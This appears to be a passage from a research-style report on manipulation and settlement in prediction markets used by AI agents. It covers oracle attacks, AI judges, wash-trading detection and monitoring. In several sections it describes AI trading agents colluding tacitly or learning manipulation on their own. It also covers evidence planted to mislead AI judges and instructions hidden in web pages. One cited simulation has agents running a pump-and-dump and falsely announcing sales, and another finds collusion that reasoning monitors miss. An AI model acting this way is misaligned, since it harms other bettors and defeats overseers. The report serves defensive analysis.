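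If Bob is likely to trade, the two instead reach the model's collusive equilibrium, the tacit arrangement described earlier in which Alice stops at 75%. Both then vote Yes whatever their own information, so a market meant to find out what they know can cause a Yes result even when both have evidence for No.

Hiding the forecast would prevent this arrangement, but it doesn't help against a bettor who can control the result without help, and it may make that attack easier. In an open pool, others can see a large bet from someone known to control the event and avoid betting against it, whereas a sealed pool hides the bet until it is too late for them to react. The risk is greatest in a market such as AgentMarket, where one agent writes the question. An agent could ask whether an account it secretly owns will post a message before noon, then bet on either answer and make it true.

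### What automation adds

A program can look for chances to manipulate on a scale no person could match. Each day has 288 five-minute bitcoin rounds, and about 6% were still undecided ten seconds before the end. That makes roughly 17 opportunities a day at unpredictable times, some in the middle of the night. A program can watch them all and trade on both exchanges within seconds.

An agent can also combine positions in different markets. One bitcoin purchase could affect a five-minute contract, a fifteen-minute contract and a pool on the same price, and the combined profit could exceed the cost of the purchase even if the profit from each one alone would not. Dai and colleagues found larger reversals when the five-minute and fifteen-minute contracts ended at the same moment, which is consistent with traders combining positions in this way. A language model could also read the rules of thousands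 of small markets and pick out the ones that depend on a single gauge or web page.

These are inferences about what agents could do. The timing of the bursts suggests that programs placed many of them, but we can't tell from the trading data whether any of those programs used a learned model. An agent might also manipulate without being told to. If it is trained to maximise its combined profit from bitcoin and the contracts, it might learn by trial and error that buying bitcoin just before settlement is profitable.

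### Which safeguards would protect a pool?

A pool that stops taking bets well before the event prevents one tactic available on Polymarket, where a trader could wait until the last seconds, buy Up if it was cheap and close to winning, and then push the underlying price up. Bettors in a pool must commit before they know whether the price will end close to its starting level. But a bettor with a large stake already in the pool can still gain from a late push, and the other bettors cannot withdraw. Polymarket's dealers could protect themselves by offering to trade less, and in the last seconds of undecided rounds they offered about 64% less than in other rounds.

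Averaging works for a bitcoin price because holding the price away from its normal level is expensive. Averaging would not protect the rain market, because rainfall is measured as a total and a bottle of water poured into the gauge adds the same amount at any hour. It also doesn't help with a question that depends on a single act, such as a public statement.

Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, but traders kept those prices in line with each other, so they were not independent. Three news sites that repeat the same agency report likewise offer no more protection than one. Three separately guarded rain gauges would do better if the rules use the middle reading, because an attacker would normally have to tamper with two of them.

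Dai and colleagues also mention limits on contract positions, a randomly chosen settlement time and a tax on bitcoin trades near settlement. A prediction market could adopt the first two but cannot tax trades on Binance. In a pool, an agent can evade a per-account limit by betting through several accounts.

A limit on the pool's total stakes is harder to evade, because an attacker cannot win more than the stakes on the losing side. If tampering with the gauge costs $1,000, it isn't worth attacking a pool that accepts at most $1,000. This protection fails if the attacker also has bets on the same gauge elsewhere, which the pool's operator may not know about.

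An operator's safest choice is to refuse any question whose result one bettor can easily decide. US law already bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. But refusing a question can also shut out informed bettors because, as Chakraborty and Das point out, the people who can influence an event are sometimes the ones who know most about it. An operator could keep the question and ban those people from betting, but would struggle to enforce the ban against agents trading from unconnected accounts. Where software writes the questions, someone would have to check each one before betting opens by estimating the cheapest way to change the recorded answer and comparing that cost with the most an attacker could win.

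## Who or what decides the outcome, and can it be corrupted?

An attacker who cannot change the event can still try to change its reported outcome, because the pool pays whichever side the oracle declares the winner. The oracle can be a data feed, the platform's staff, a vote among holders of a digital token, or an AI judge. These differ in which questions they can answer and in who makes the final decision when someone disputes the result.

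### Four kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides settlement into proposing an answer and checking it. A data feed such as Chainlink's does both automatically. This is quick and works well for prices and sports scores, but a feed cannot determine whether a joint press statement amounts to an "agreement".

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), an operations team checks each result against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. People can interpret almost any question, but bettors have to trust the company, and its staff have to work on every market.

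Polymarket relies on UMA, a protocol in which token holders vote on disputed answers. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the answer stands. An objector must put up an equal bond, and the token holders then vote, which takes two to four days. Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals.

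Most disputes seem to have innocent causes. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes, and in 54% of them the verdict was that someone had proposed an answer too early. In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only experienced proposers on an approved list submit answers for Polymarket, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA says that Polymarket decides which markets use the list, that anyone can still object, and that the token vote remains final.

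A $750 bond can discourage bettors in a small pool from disputing a false result. Suppose a pool on whether it will rain has $600 on Yes and $500 on No. The day stays dry, but someone proposes Yes. A bettor with $100 on No is owed $220, but must risk $750 to get it. Ignoring any share of the proposer's bond, disputing is worthwhile only if the bettor is at least 77% sure that the voters will get the answer right.

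An AI judge can attempt any question people can put into words, without a staff or a vote. Its verdict is final unless the rules allow an appeal.

| Oracle | Questions it suits | Who has the last word | What an attacker would target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Prices, scores and other figures in a standard format | The chosen sources and the rule that combines them | The sources, or the thing they measure |
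| Platform staff | Almost any question with a public answer | The company | The employees who decide |
| Token-holder vote | Almost any question with a public answer | Whoever controls enough of the voting tokens | The voters |
| AI judge | Questions that written evidence can settle | The model, unless the rules allow an appeal | The evidence, the prompt or the operator |

### The mineral-deal market

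In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. It attracted about $7 million in trading. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the implied probability of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached an agreement.

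Someone proposed Yes too early, someone else objected, and UMA's voters upheld the proposal. The news report *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified one Yes voter with about 1.3 million UMA tokens, one of the five largest stakes. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon but denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds.

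Clear public evidence didn't protect the No bettors, because the vote was final. The case is weaker evidence that somebody corrupted the vote for money. According to the same news report, none of the participants seems to have made a large profit. The $7 million in trading volume also overstates the amount at stake, because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

UMA's penalties may give large voters more influence than their tokens alone would. Kota notes that voters who choose the incorrect answer forfeit some of their stake, and Liu and colleagues point out that the winning answer is correct by definition once a vote is final. A small voter who knows that there is no deal, but expects the large voters to choose Yes, can therefore avoid a penalty by voting Yes too.

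*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some UMA token holders voted on disputed markets in which they held positions. Such a position doesn't prove that a vote was dishonest, since people who follow a question closely are also likely to bet on it. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

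### How much stake makes a false verdict unprofitable?

Once a result is clear, contracts on the losing side trade for almost nothing. Suppose an attacker buys a million of them at 2 cents each, for $20,000. If the attacker can then change the result of the vote that decides the outcome, each contract pays $1, for a gain of $980,000. The market has economic security against this attack only if the voters who support the false outcome forfeit at least $980,000 between them.

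The total stake behind the vote has to be larger, because an attacker doesn't need all the votes. If π is the possible gain and α is the share of the votes needed to win, Liu and colleagues require a total stake of at least

π / α

UMA's threshold is 65%, so the total here must be $980,000 / 0.65, or about $1.51 million. The table shows the attacker's result for different totals, assuming it forfeits everything it votes with.

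| Total stake behind the vote | Stake needed to win | Attacker's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $325,000 | $655,000 profit |
| $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $330,000 profit |
| $1,507,692 | $980,000 | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,300,000 | $320,000 loss |

Bribing voters is no cheaper than owning the tokens, since voters who expect to forfeit $980,000 would want at least that much in return.

Under UMA's rules, however, an attacker who wins the vote forfeits nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt verdict would lower the price of its token. If the price fell by 20%, an attacker with $980,000 in tokens would lose $196,000 and still be $784,000 ahead.

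In a pool that closes before the event, an attacker can't buy losing bets at 2 cents after the result is known, but everyone who bet on the losing side already has a reason to want a false verdict. If a $100,000 pool has $90,000 on the correct outcome and $10,000 on the other, a false verdict pays the losers $100,000. Because the possible gain is the whole pool, the stake behind the vote should be about $154,000 at a 65% threshold. A sealed pool would have to publish its total before the vote so that people could check that the stake was large enough.

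### A vote with a second review

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that makes voters pay for a false verdict even if they win the vote. It begins like UMA, with a bonded proposal that stands unless somebody objects. If somebody does, the software estimates the most an attacker could gain, for instance by using the value of all open contracts. It then offers a reward for voting, and the vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake.

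The market pays out once the votes have settled the outcome, but the winning voters' stakes stay locked for a period afterwards. During that time, anyone can put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the verdict was objectively wrong, the original payout stands, but the voters who supported the verdict forfeit their stakes, which go towards compensating the users who lost out.

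Voters can back several markets with the same stake, so the software also checks that no voter is overcommitted. A voter with a $100,000 stake could be the only backer of one market that requires $60,000, but not of two such markets at once.

The reward has to cover each voter's cost of checking the evidence, which is the same however much money the voter has. If checking costs $1, a single voter with $1.5 million will do it for $1, while a thousand voters with $1,500 each would need $1,000 in total.

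Liu and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulation based on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026, using the actual stakes of UMA's voters at the time. The records don't include what it cost voters to check the evidence, so they assumed an average of 20 cents, $1 or $4 per voter. For 99% of the markets with enough stake, a reward of about $20, $120 or $480 respectively would have been sufficient. Even the highest of these is less than one forfeited $750 bond.

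These rewards are low because the protocol can often rely on one or a few large voters. That saves money, but it leaves fewer people to notice an honest mistake.

In another 24 markets, all of UMA's voters together had too little stake to make an attack unprofitable. These markets are less than 1% of the total, but an attacker would look for them because it can choose its target. Liu and colleagues suggest sending such markets straight to the trusted reviewer.

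The proof that attacks on the protocol don't pay assumes that somebody appeals against every manipulated verdict in time and that the reviewer always judges correctly. Suppose manipulated verdicts are overturned only 80% of the time. An attacker who risks $980,000 to gain $980,000 then loses $784,000 in stake on average and makes an average profit of $196,000. To remove that profit, the total stake would have to rise from $1.51 million to $1.88 million. If the attacker could bribe the reviewer, no amount of stake would be enough. The protocol therefore still needs a trusted party, although that party has to act only on appeals and on markets that the voters cannot secure.

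### Questions without a clear answer

The protocol also assumes that each question has one correct answer, because otherwise the reviewer cannot tell which voters were wrong. But several large disputes have been about what the question meant. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" peace deal with Iran. The parties reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed about whether it counted.

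Traders in another market bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June (The Defiant, 2026). Trading in the contract had exceeded $60 million. No was proposed as the outcome twice and disputed both times. During the dispute, Yes traded at only 12 cents, even though the sale had taken place before the deadline. Liu and colleagues cite a report that traders later sued Polymarket over a No ruling.

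Larger stakes don't help with such questions. One sentence in the bitcoin market's rules, written before betting opened, could have settled whether the date of the sale or the date of its disclosure counted. Any decision made after that takes money from one side or the other.

### How accurate are AI judges?

Kota tested AI judges on 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in May 2025 or later, and counted a verdict as correct if it matched Kalshi's. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 nano in the description of the method and GPT-4o in the results tables. For each question, all three received the same packet of up to ten web sources.

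Kota compared single models with two kinds of panel. In one, the three models answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model also read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Method | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always answering No | 59.0% |
| Single models | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
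| Debate, then majority vote | 76.1% |

The better panel got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But they mostly failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Kota's figures don't support the paper's conclusion that debate did harm because confident models talked others out of correct answers. During the debate, models changed a correct answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a correct one 43 times. The net loss of two out of 3,567 individual answers is far too small to explain a gap of about seven percentage points. The first step, before any debate, was meant to be the same in both tests, but when all three models agreed at that step, they were right 80% of the time in the test with debate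 and 88% in the test without it. Something else probably differed between the two tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether debate helps or hurts.

Missing evidence caused some of the errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television programme *Saturday Night Live* during a particular season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99. The sources contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a reported figure as evidence that the index had not reached that level.

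The weighted panel was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies. Kota suggests getting prices directly from a data service, which would be a better oracle for many of the cryptocurrency questions than a model reading news articles.

The models had to answer Yes or No even if the sources didn't contain the answer. Kota worked out afterwards what would have happened if the system had settled a question only when all three models agreed with high confidence, and sent the rest to people. It would have settled 563 questions (47%) and got all but 12 of them right (97.9%). Agreement alone was a much weaker safeguard, because the models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 114 of them. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

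More capable models that search for their own evidence would probably do better than these three. Kota describes an earlier Chainlink test in which a single model got 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes right, with 99.7% accuracy in sports and 84.3% in politics. However, Chainlink used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get more press coverage, and didn't rule out that the model had seen some of the answers in training.

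UMA has built its own AI oracle, which Kota says costs about half a cent per answer. It can answer that it is too early to decide, which would have been right in the mineral-deal market. But it also checks its answers against live Polymarket prices, and that check would have favoured the wrong answer there once the price of Yes jumped.

### What a rerun confirms

Delphi, Gensyn's market for AI agents, is a kind of parimutuel pool that quotes a price throughout trading, so its bets are not sealed. The only detailed description of Delphi comes from Gensyn, which doesn't publish accuracy figures for its AI judges.

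The creator of a Delphi market chooses the AI judge and writes its prompt. One option is a model from a list selected by Gensyn, which is fast but requires trust in whoever runs it. The other is an open-source model run in Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which produces a receipt that lets anyone rerun the calculation and compare the answers. Settlement takes a little longer with the second option.

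If the rerun gives the same answer, the operator did not secretly switch models or change the output, but the answer may still be false. An exact rerun with the ten sources in the Glen Powell example would return No every time. A fresh search might find the missing article, but the judge would then be making a new decision on new evidence, which wouldn't confirm the old calculation. The hardware certificates that identify AgentMarket's models can't show that an answer is true either.

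Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* accepts that an oracle will not always find the true answer, and argues that the oracle's most important role is to be binding. Before betting opens, the market would fix a sequence of procedures, such as a simple program, then an AI judge for unclear cases, then a panel of judges. Nobody could change this sequence after seeing who would benefit. This would prevent the late reinterpretation that bettors complain about on Polymarket, but a binding procedure can still pay the wrong side.

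Fixing the rules in advance also gives power to whoever writes them. In Delphi, the market's creator writes the judge's prompt and keeps a financial position in the market. Gensyn found in testing that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, so it now gives creators templates for sources, definitions and unusual cases. These should reduce careless mistakes but are less likely to stop a creator who deliberately leaves a gap in the rules and bets on the side that benefits.

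### Misleading evidence and shared errors

An AI judge has no stake to forfeit, so corrupting it costs only what the attacker spends on deceiving it. Suppose the attacker again buys a million losing contracts for $20,000 and spends $5,000 planting misleading reports online. If the reports cause the judge to rule in the attacker's favor, the contracts pay $1 million. The attack is profitable on average if it works more than once in 40 attempts.

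Kota names planted evidence as a risk but does not test it. A panel of three models that share one set of sources offers limited protection, because every model reads the same false report. If the report leads only two of them to the wrong verdict, the disagreement could prompt a person to look at the case, but if it misleads all three, the verdict may look like one of the safest to settle automatically.

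Naming a few trusted sources in advance makes it harder to plant evidence, although an attacker can then concentrate on those sources. Requiring confirmation from independent sources makes an attack harder still. The judge's software should also treat everything in the sources as evidence and never as instructions, since a web page can contain instructions meant for the model that reads it.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes paying people to submit evidence, with larger rewards for evidence that changes the judge's estimate more. The judge is supposed to reject anything irrelevant, incorrect or duplicated. If someone disputes its decision, the judge reconsiders the evidence alongside the counter-argument. This would give opponents a better chance of exposing a false report. But a convincing fake could win its author's bet and earn them a reward, and the appeal goes back to the same judge.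 The paper acknowledges that the judge remains a central point of failure.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kota's models came from three companies and still shared most of their errors. Models from the same family have similar training, so their errors would probably overlap even more. If all the Resolver agents in AgentMarket ran on one model and read the same pages, five votes might be little more reliable than one.

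Token votes could develop the same weakness. The 20-cent estimate in Liu and colleagues' simulation is for voters who use AI to check the evidence. If most of them use the same model, the vote depends on a single reading of the evidence, even if many voters have staked tokens. Bettors who use that model may also miss an error in that reading and so see no reason to object.

### Betting on the judge instead of the event

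Bettors are paid according to the verdict, so they have to forecast mistakes as well as the event. Suppose p is the chance of rain, a is the chance that the judge misses a true Yes, and b is the chance that it declares Yes by mistake. The chance of a Yes verdict is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If rain is 60% likely, and the judge wrongly rules No on one rainy day in five but never wrongly rules Yes, the probability of a Yes verdict is only 48%. In a pool split evenly between Yes and No, an agent that knows this would bet on No even though it expects rain. As other agents do the same, the implied probability moves towards 48%, which misleads anyone who reads it as a weather forecast. If the judge instead errs only 2% of the time in each direction, the probability of a Yes verdict is 59.6%, so the effect is negligible.

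Human bettors already do this. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* says that traders' central question used to be "what will UMA decide?" Now that Polymarket clarifies disputed rules itself, traders also have to guess whether it will step in. The 12-cent price for Yes in the bitcoin-sale market makes sense as a forecast of the vote, whatever the right answer was.

An AI judge is easier to study than a group of voters, because an agent can run the same model with the same prompt as often as it likes. Before the event, these runs can show how the judge treats conflicting reports or a missing reading, though not whether it will rain. After the event, an agent that already has the evidence the judge is likely to see may be able to predict the verdict almost exactly, which is valuable if betting is still open. Sealing the bets doesn't prevent any of this, but closing the pool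 before the event stops agents from betting once they have that evidence.

The features that make a settlement easy to check also make it easy to test in advance. A market could keep the prompt secret, but bettors would then have to trust the operator. It could also publish a list of models and pick one at random at settlement. This would make the verdict harder to predict, though less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

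### When an AI judge is good enough

AI judges have advantages in small markets. A UMA dispute takes days and ties up $1,500 in bonds, more than the entire $1,100 rain pool. A model can reach a verdict quickly for a few cents or less, and its instructions can be locked before anyone bets. Unlike some of UMA's voters, the model has no bet on the outcome, but the people who choose it, write its prompt or supply its evidence may well have one.

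For a large pool, these advantages don't justify letting a single model make the final decision. A 2% error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how the model would perform when somebody stands to gain $980,000 and has prepared the evidence. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) suggests that language models could assist existing oracles instead of replacing them. It puts the trading volume of Polymarket's disputed markets at $972 million.

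An AI judge could propose the answer and leave disputes to people. The judge could abstain when the evidence is thin, and the market would wait before paying so that bettors who would lose money from a mistake could object. The bond for objecting has to suit the size of the pool and the bettors' confidence in whoever decides the dispute. For example, a bettor who is owed $220 and is only 60% sure of a correct decision will not post a bond of more than $330.

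## Can abuse be detected when the bets are hidden?

Anyone can investigate trading on Polymarket, because a public blockchain records every completed trade. According to *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), each record gives the price, the amount and the addresses of both parties. A sealed pool may never publish that much, so detecting abuse there depends on what the pool reveals after betting closes, and to whom.

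### What public trade records show

Researchers have used these records to look for wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or a partner to create false volume. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why people might have done this on Polymarket: one person could open any number of wallets, trading was free, and users hoped the company would give tokens to active traders. False volume can mislead people who read the forecast, since they may take heavy trading as a sign that many people stand behind the price.

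*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) applied a simple test to 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets from 28 February to 27 March 2026. A trade counted as suspect if the same wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets traded with each other twice within about four minutes and the one that accepted an offer in the first trade posted the offer in the second. The suspect share was 0.97% in the median market and 22.2% in the highest.

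Dubach calls this a lower bound because the test misses schemes that involve more wallets. But the test could also flag two honest dealers whose programs happened to trade with each other twice in a few minutes, so the true figure could be lower.

Sirolly and colleagues found many schemes that such a test would miss. In a market on US job growth in December 2024, one wallet sold 95 shares to a second, which sold them to a third, and so on. The sales were at first 10 to 14 seconds apart. Each wallet bought from one partner and sold to another, so no two wallets traded with each other in both directions.

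Their own method looks for groups of wallets that trade mainly among themselves. Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its trading in markets where it closed out its position. The software then repeatedly replaces each score with

½ × (starting score + average score of the wallet's trading partners)

until the scores settle. The average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet trades more. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both end at 1. A dealer who always closes its positions, but trades only with customers who hold their shares until the result, ends at 0.67. The method flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, so it would leave this dealer alone.

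### Why the estimates differ

Fan and colleagues applied the same network method to the markets they studied. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used a cruder indicator of wash trading and excluded buyers who traded mostly with very few partners.

| Study | What it flags | Polymarket trades covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubach | Self-trades and pairs that swap roles within four minutes | 600 markets, February–March 2026 | 0.97% in the median market |
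| Sirolly and colleagues | Pairs that open and close positions with each other within three minutes | All markets, November 2022–October 2025 | 7.5% of shares |
| Sirolly and colleagues | Groups that trade mainly among themselves | All markets, November 2022–October 2025 | 24.2% of shares |
| Fan and colleagues | Groups that trade mainly among themselves | Markets in their study, to September 2026 | 13.8% of shares |
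| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Buyers with very few trading partners | Two-outcome markets, November 2022–March 2026 | 3.9% of money paid |

Dubach's 0.97% is for a typical market and the 24.2% is for the whole platform, so the two estimates disagree less than they appear to. The network method found no wash trading in more than 90% of markets, so its median would be zero.

The method still makes a large difference. On the same data, the pair rule found less than a third as much as the network method. Sirolly and colleagues' weekly estimate also varied widely over time, reaching nearly 60% of volume in December 2024, staying below 5% from June to late September 2025, and rising to about 20% in early October.

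Measuring volume in shares instead of dollars gives cheap contracts a lot of weight. Traders exchanged 326.5 million shares in a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, but paid only $2.6 million for them. The network method flagged 98.5% of that volume. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's test flagged 17.7% of wallets but little of the money. Many of those wallets may belong to people who traded only once or twice, since a wallet with one trade can have only one trading partner.

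Nobody knows which estimate is closest, because there is no list of proven wash trades to check them against. Fortune (2025) reports that the Columbia University team behind the network method treats its figures as estimates. Money transfers between wallets offer a partial check. Sirolly and colleagues used them to link 1,028 wallets that had traded $407 million for a combined loss of $511. Their method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group, but only 8.7% of the trading in another suspicious group of 890 wallets.

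It also flagged nothing in the main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, because no threshold clearly separated suspects from other traders. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume there, according to Fortune (2024). The lack of flagged trades therefore doesn't show that a market is free of abuse.

### Looking for abuse in a pool

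In a pool, an owner can create false volume by betting on both sides from two accounts. If others have staked $500 on each side, adding $100 to each raises the pool from $1,000 to $1,200. With no fee, the owner gets the $200 back whichever side wins. With a 5% fee, the owner would lose $10.

The network method can't find these bets, because a pool has no trading partners to link. Investigators would have to compare the accounts' sides, stakes, timing and funding across many pools. *ManiScope* (2026) describes similar work on crypto tokens, where analysts group addresses that probably share an owner and look for related accounts that repeatedly trade in the same direction within a short time.

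Repeated opposite bets by two agents are much stronger evidence of abuse than repeated matching ones. Suppose 1,000 independent agents each back the favourite in 90% of pools. Any two of them take the same side 82% of the time and opposite sides 18% of the time. By chance, more than 9,000 pairs would be expected to take the same side 20 times in a row, but almost certainly no pair would take opposite sides 20 times in a row. Agents that use the same model would agree even more often. Shared funding adds some evidence, but according to *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), it isn't enough to classify trades as wash trading.

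A cartel is harder to find, even when investigators can see every stake. In the earlier example, two colluding agents each staked $250 on Yes, which they knew to be 80% likely. Two competing agents who thought Yes was 73% likely would stake the same amounts. An investigator who could not see the agents' estimates would have to test whether Yes won more than 73% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the investigator would need more than 200 such pools to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the agents might have been competing and underestimated the chance of Yes.

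Researchers have also developed tests for insider trading on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) distinguishes tests of a wallet's record from tests of a whole market. One market-level test measures how much of a price move happened before the event. It would not work in a sealed pool, which has no price until betting closes. A test of a wallet's record could work, but only if the pool eventually reveals its bets.

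### Three disclosure rules

A pool could publish every bet after closing, publish only the total for each side, or publish the totals and let an appointed auditor see the bets. The table assumes that deposits and payouts don't reveal the bets.

| Rule | What the public sees | What rival agents see | What investigators see | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets published after closing | Every account's side and stake | The same | The same | Nobody needs to vouch for the published bets |
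| Only totals published | The total on each side | The totals and their own bets | The totals | Whoever calculates the totals, unless a proof covers them |
| Bets open to an auditor | The totals and the auditor's report | The totals, the report and their own bets | The auditor sees every bet, others see the totals | The auditor, to keep the bets secret and report honestly |

Under all three rules, bettors who encrypt their bets for a committee must also trust it not to read them early.

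Publishing the bets lets outsiders check each other's work. The wash-trading estimates above differ widely, but readers can find out why because the researchers used public records. But cartel members can also use the published bets to check whether a partner kept to the agreed stake.

Publishing only the totals removes that easy check on partners, but it also leaves investigators with little evidence. If a pool grows from $1,000 to $1,200 and the split stays even, the extra $200 could come from two honest bettors or one wash trader. Some crypto exchanges also withhold account names, so researchers look for unusual statistical patterns in the trades. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) uses such patterns to judge whether a market's activity looks regular, but does not try to identify individual wash trades. A pool that publishes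 two numbers per question gives researchers even less data than these exchanges do.

Even a large amount of data may not make up for a missing detail. Dubach collected 30 billion updates from Polymarket's public order-book feed, which doesn't show who started each trade. Guesses from the feed about who did matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

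An auditor can look for linked accounts without showing every bet to the cartel. Cartel members can still reveal their bets to each other privately, but an investigator might find the messages they have to exchange to do so. The auditor should get access only after betting closes, because knowing early how the bets are split is worth money. It should also publish its detection rule. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a report that 1% of bets are suspect means that the pool is fairly clean or that the auditor used a test like Dubach's.

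For a large pool where the same agents meet repeatedly, the best choice is probably an auditor independent of the operator and the bettors. A small pool that cannot find such an auditor would do better to publish the individual bets. This makes a cartel easier to run, but if the pool published only totals, nobody could investigate one.

### Checking requests one at a time

An operator can also monitor the agents' messages and requests. Many agent wallets already check each payment or trade before it goes through. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a check misses in a simulated crypto exchange. Ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, traded and messaged each other for 72 rounds. Their prompts gave them roles, some dishonest. For instance, one wealthy trader had instructions to launch a token, recruit a promoter and plan an exit.

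In four of the eight runs, another language model reviewed each financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Flagged requests still went through. The reviewer saw recent messages from the agent making the request, but not from the other agents.

In one run, the wealthy trader created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to build interest in it. The promoter bought some and publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold. A third agent then bought MOON, citing the promoter's analysis. When the wealthy trader and the promoter tried to sell, the reviewer blocked them, but both announced that they had sold. Much later, the reviewer blocked four more attempts by the wealthy trader to sell. It flagged the fifth attempt but didn't block it, and by the end of that round the trader no longer held any MOON.

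Across the four runs, the reviewer labelled 2,878 requests as possible abuse and blocked 17.5% of them. It blocked 45.8% of those it labelled as pump-and-dump (a scheme in which organisers talk up an asset and then sell it), 11.2% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation and 4.0% of those it labelled as wash trading. The labels came from the reviewer itself and nobody established which requests were really abusive, so these percentages are not detection rates. Li and colleagues also didn't test a broader monitor that could see all the agents, so their results don't show how much one would catch.

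A cartel in a betting pool would be even harder to spot by checking requests. Each member asks to stake $250 at favourable odds, which is a reasonable bet on its own. The harm comes from each member staking $183 less than it would if they were competing. A check on requests can't prevent this because it can only block bets that agents try to place. A monitor would have to connect the agents' messages with their stakes over several rounds.

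### Does written reasoning reveal collusion?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator may be able to read it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models in pricing games with two or three sellers. Some colluding models accurately described what they were doing without identifying it as harmful. The paper concludes that monitoring the reasoning is not enough and that regulators also need to examine the prices.

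This ambiguity would probably be worse in a pool. An agent might write that it is staking less to protect its odds, but an agent acting alone would also have good reason to do that.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents with an implicit prompt to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored. Language models that read the agents' reasoning did not rate it as noticeably more collusive, but these models had only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a more capable one might have detected a difference. The paper calls the result initial evidence.

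Reading agents' written reasoning can also produce false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, agents talked about price wars but never started one. The reasoning can therefore suggest which agents to investigate, but it can neither prove abuse nor rule it out. Tran and Yu's forced-deviation test gives better evidence.

### Identifiers, logs and tests

Li and colleagues cite earlier work that proposes identifiers and activity logs for tracing what AI agents do. An identifier could show that the same registered agent placed bets in several pools, but the registry would also have to verify owners to show that one person ran ten of the agents.

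A log could show that two agents agreed on a stake before they bet. If the agent immediately publishes a hash of each entry, the owner can't rewrite the entry later, but could still leave out a conversation that took place elsewhere. Logs also need the right details. Li and colleagues controlled their whole simulation, yet their records did not show whether messages arrived or which request caused a change in an agent's balance. For a pool, a useful log would connect each message and request to the agent that sent it, the bet it led to and the final payment.

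Tests before deployment can show how an agent behaves when a rival cheats. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues for certifying agents that make market decisions. But a certificate would have to cover the prompt as well as the model. When Tran and Yu added a price to the prompts of 19 trained versions of a small model, 12 kept charging that price instead of the one they had learned. An owner could therefore change an agent's behaviour after the test by editing only the prompt.

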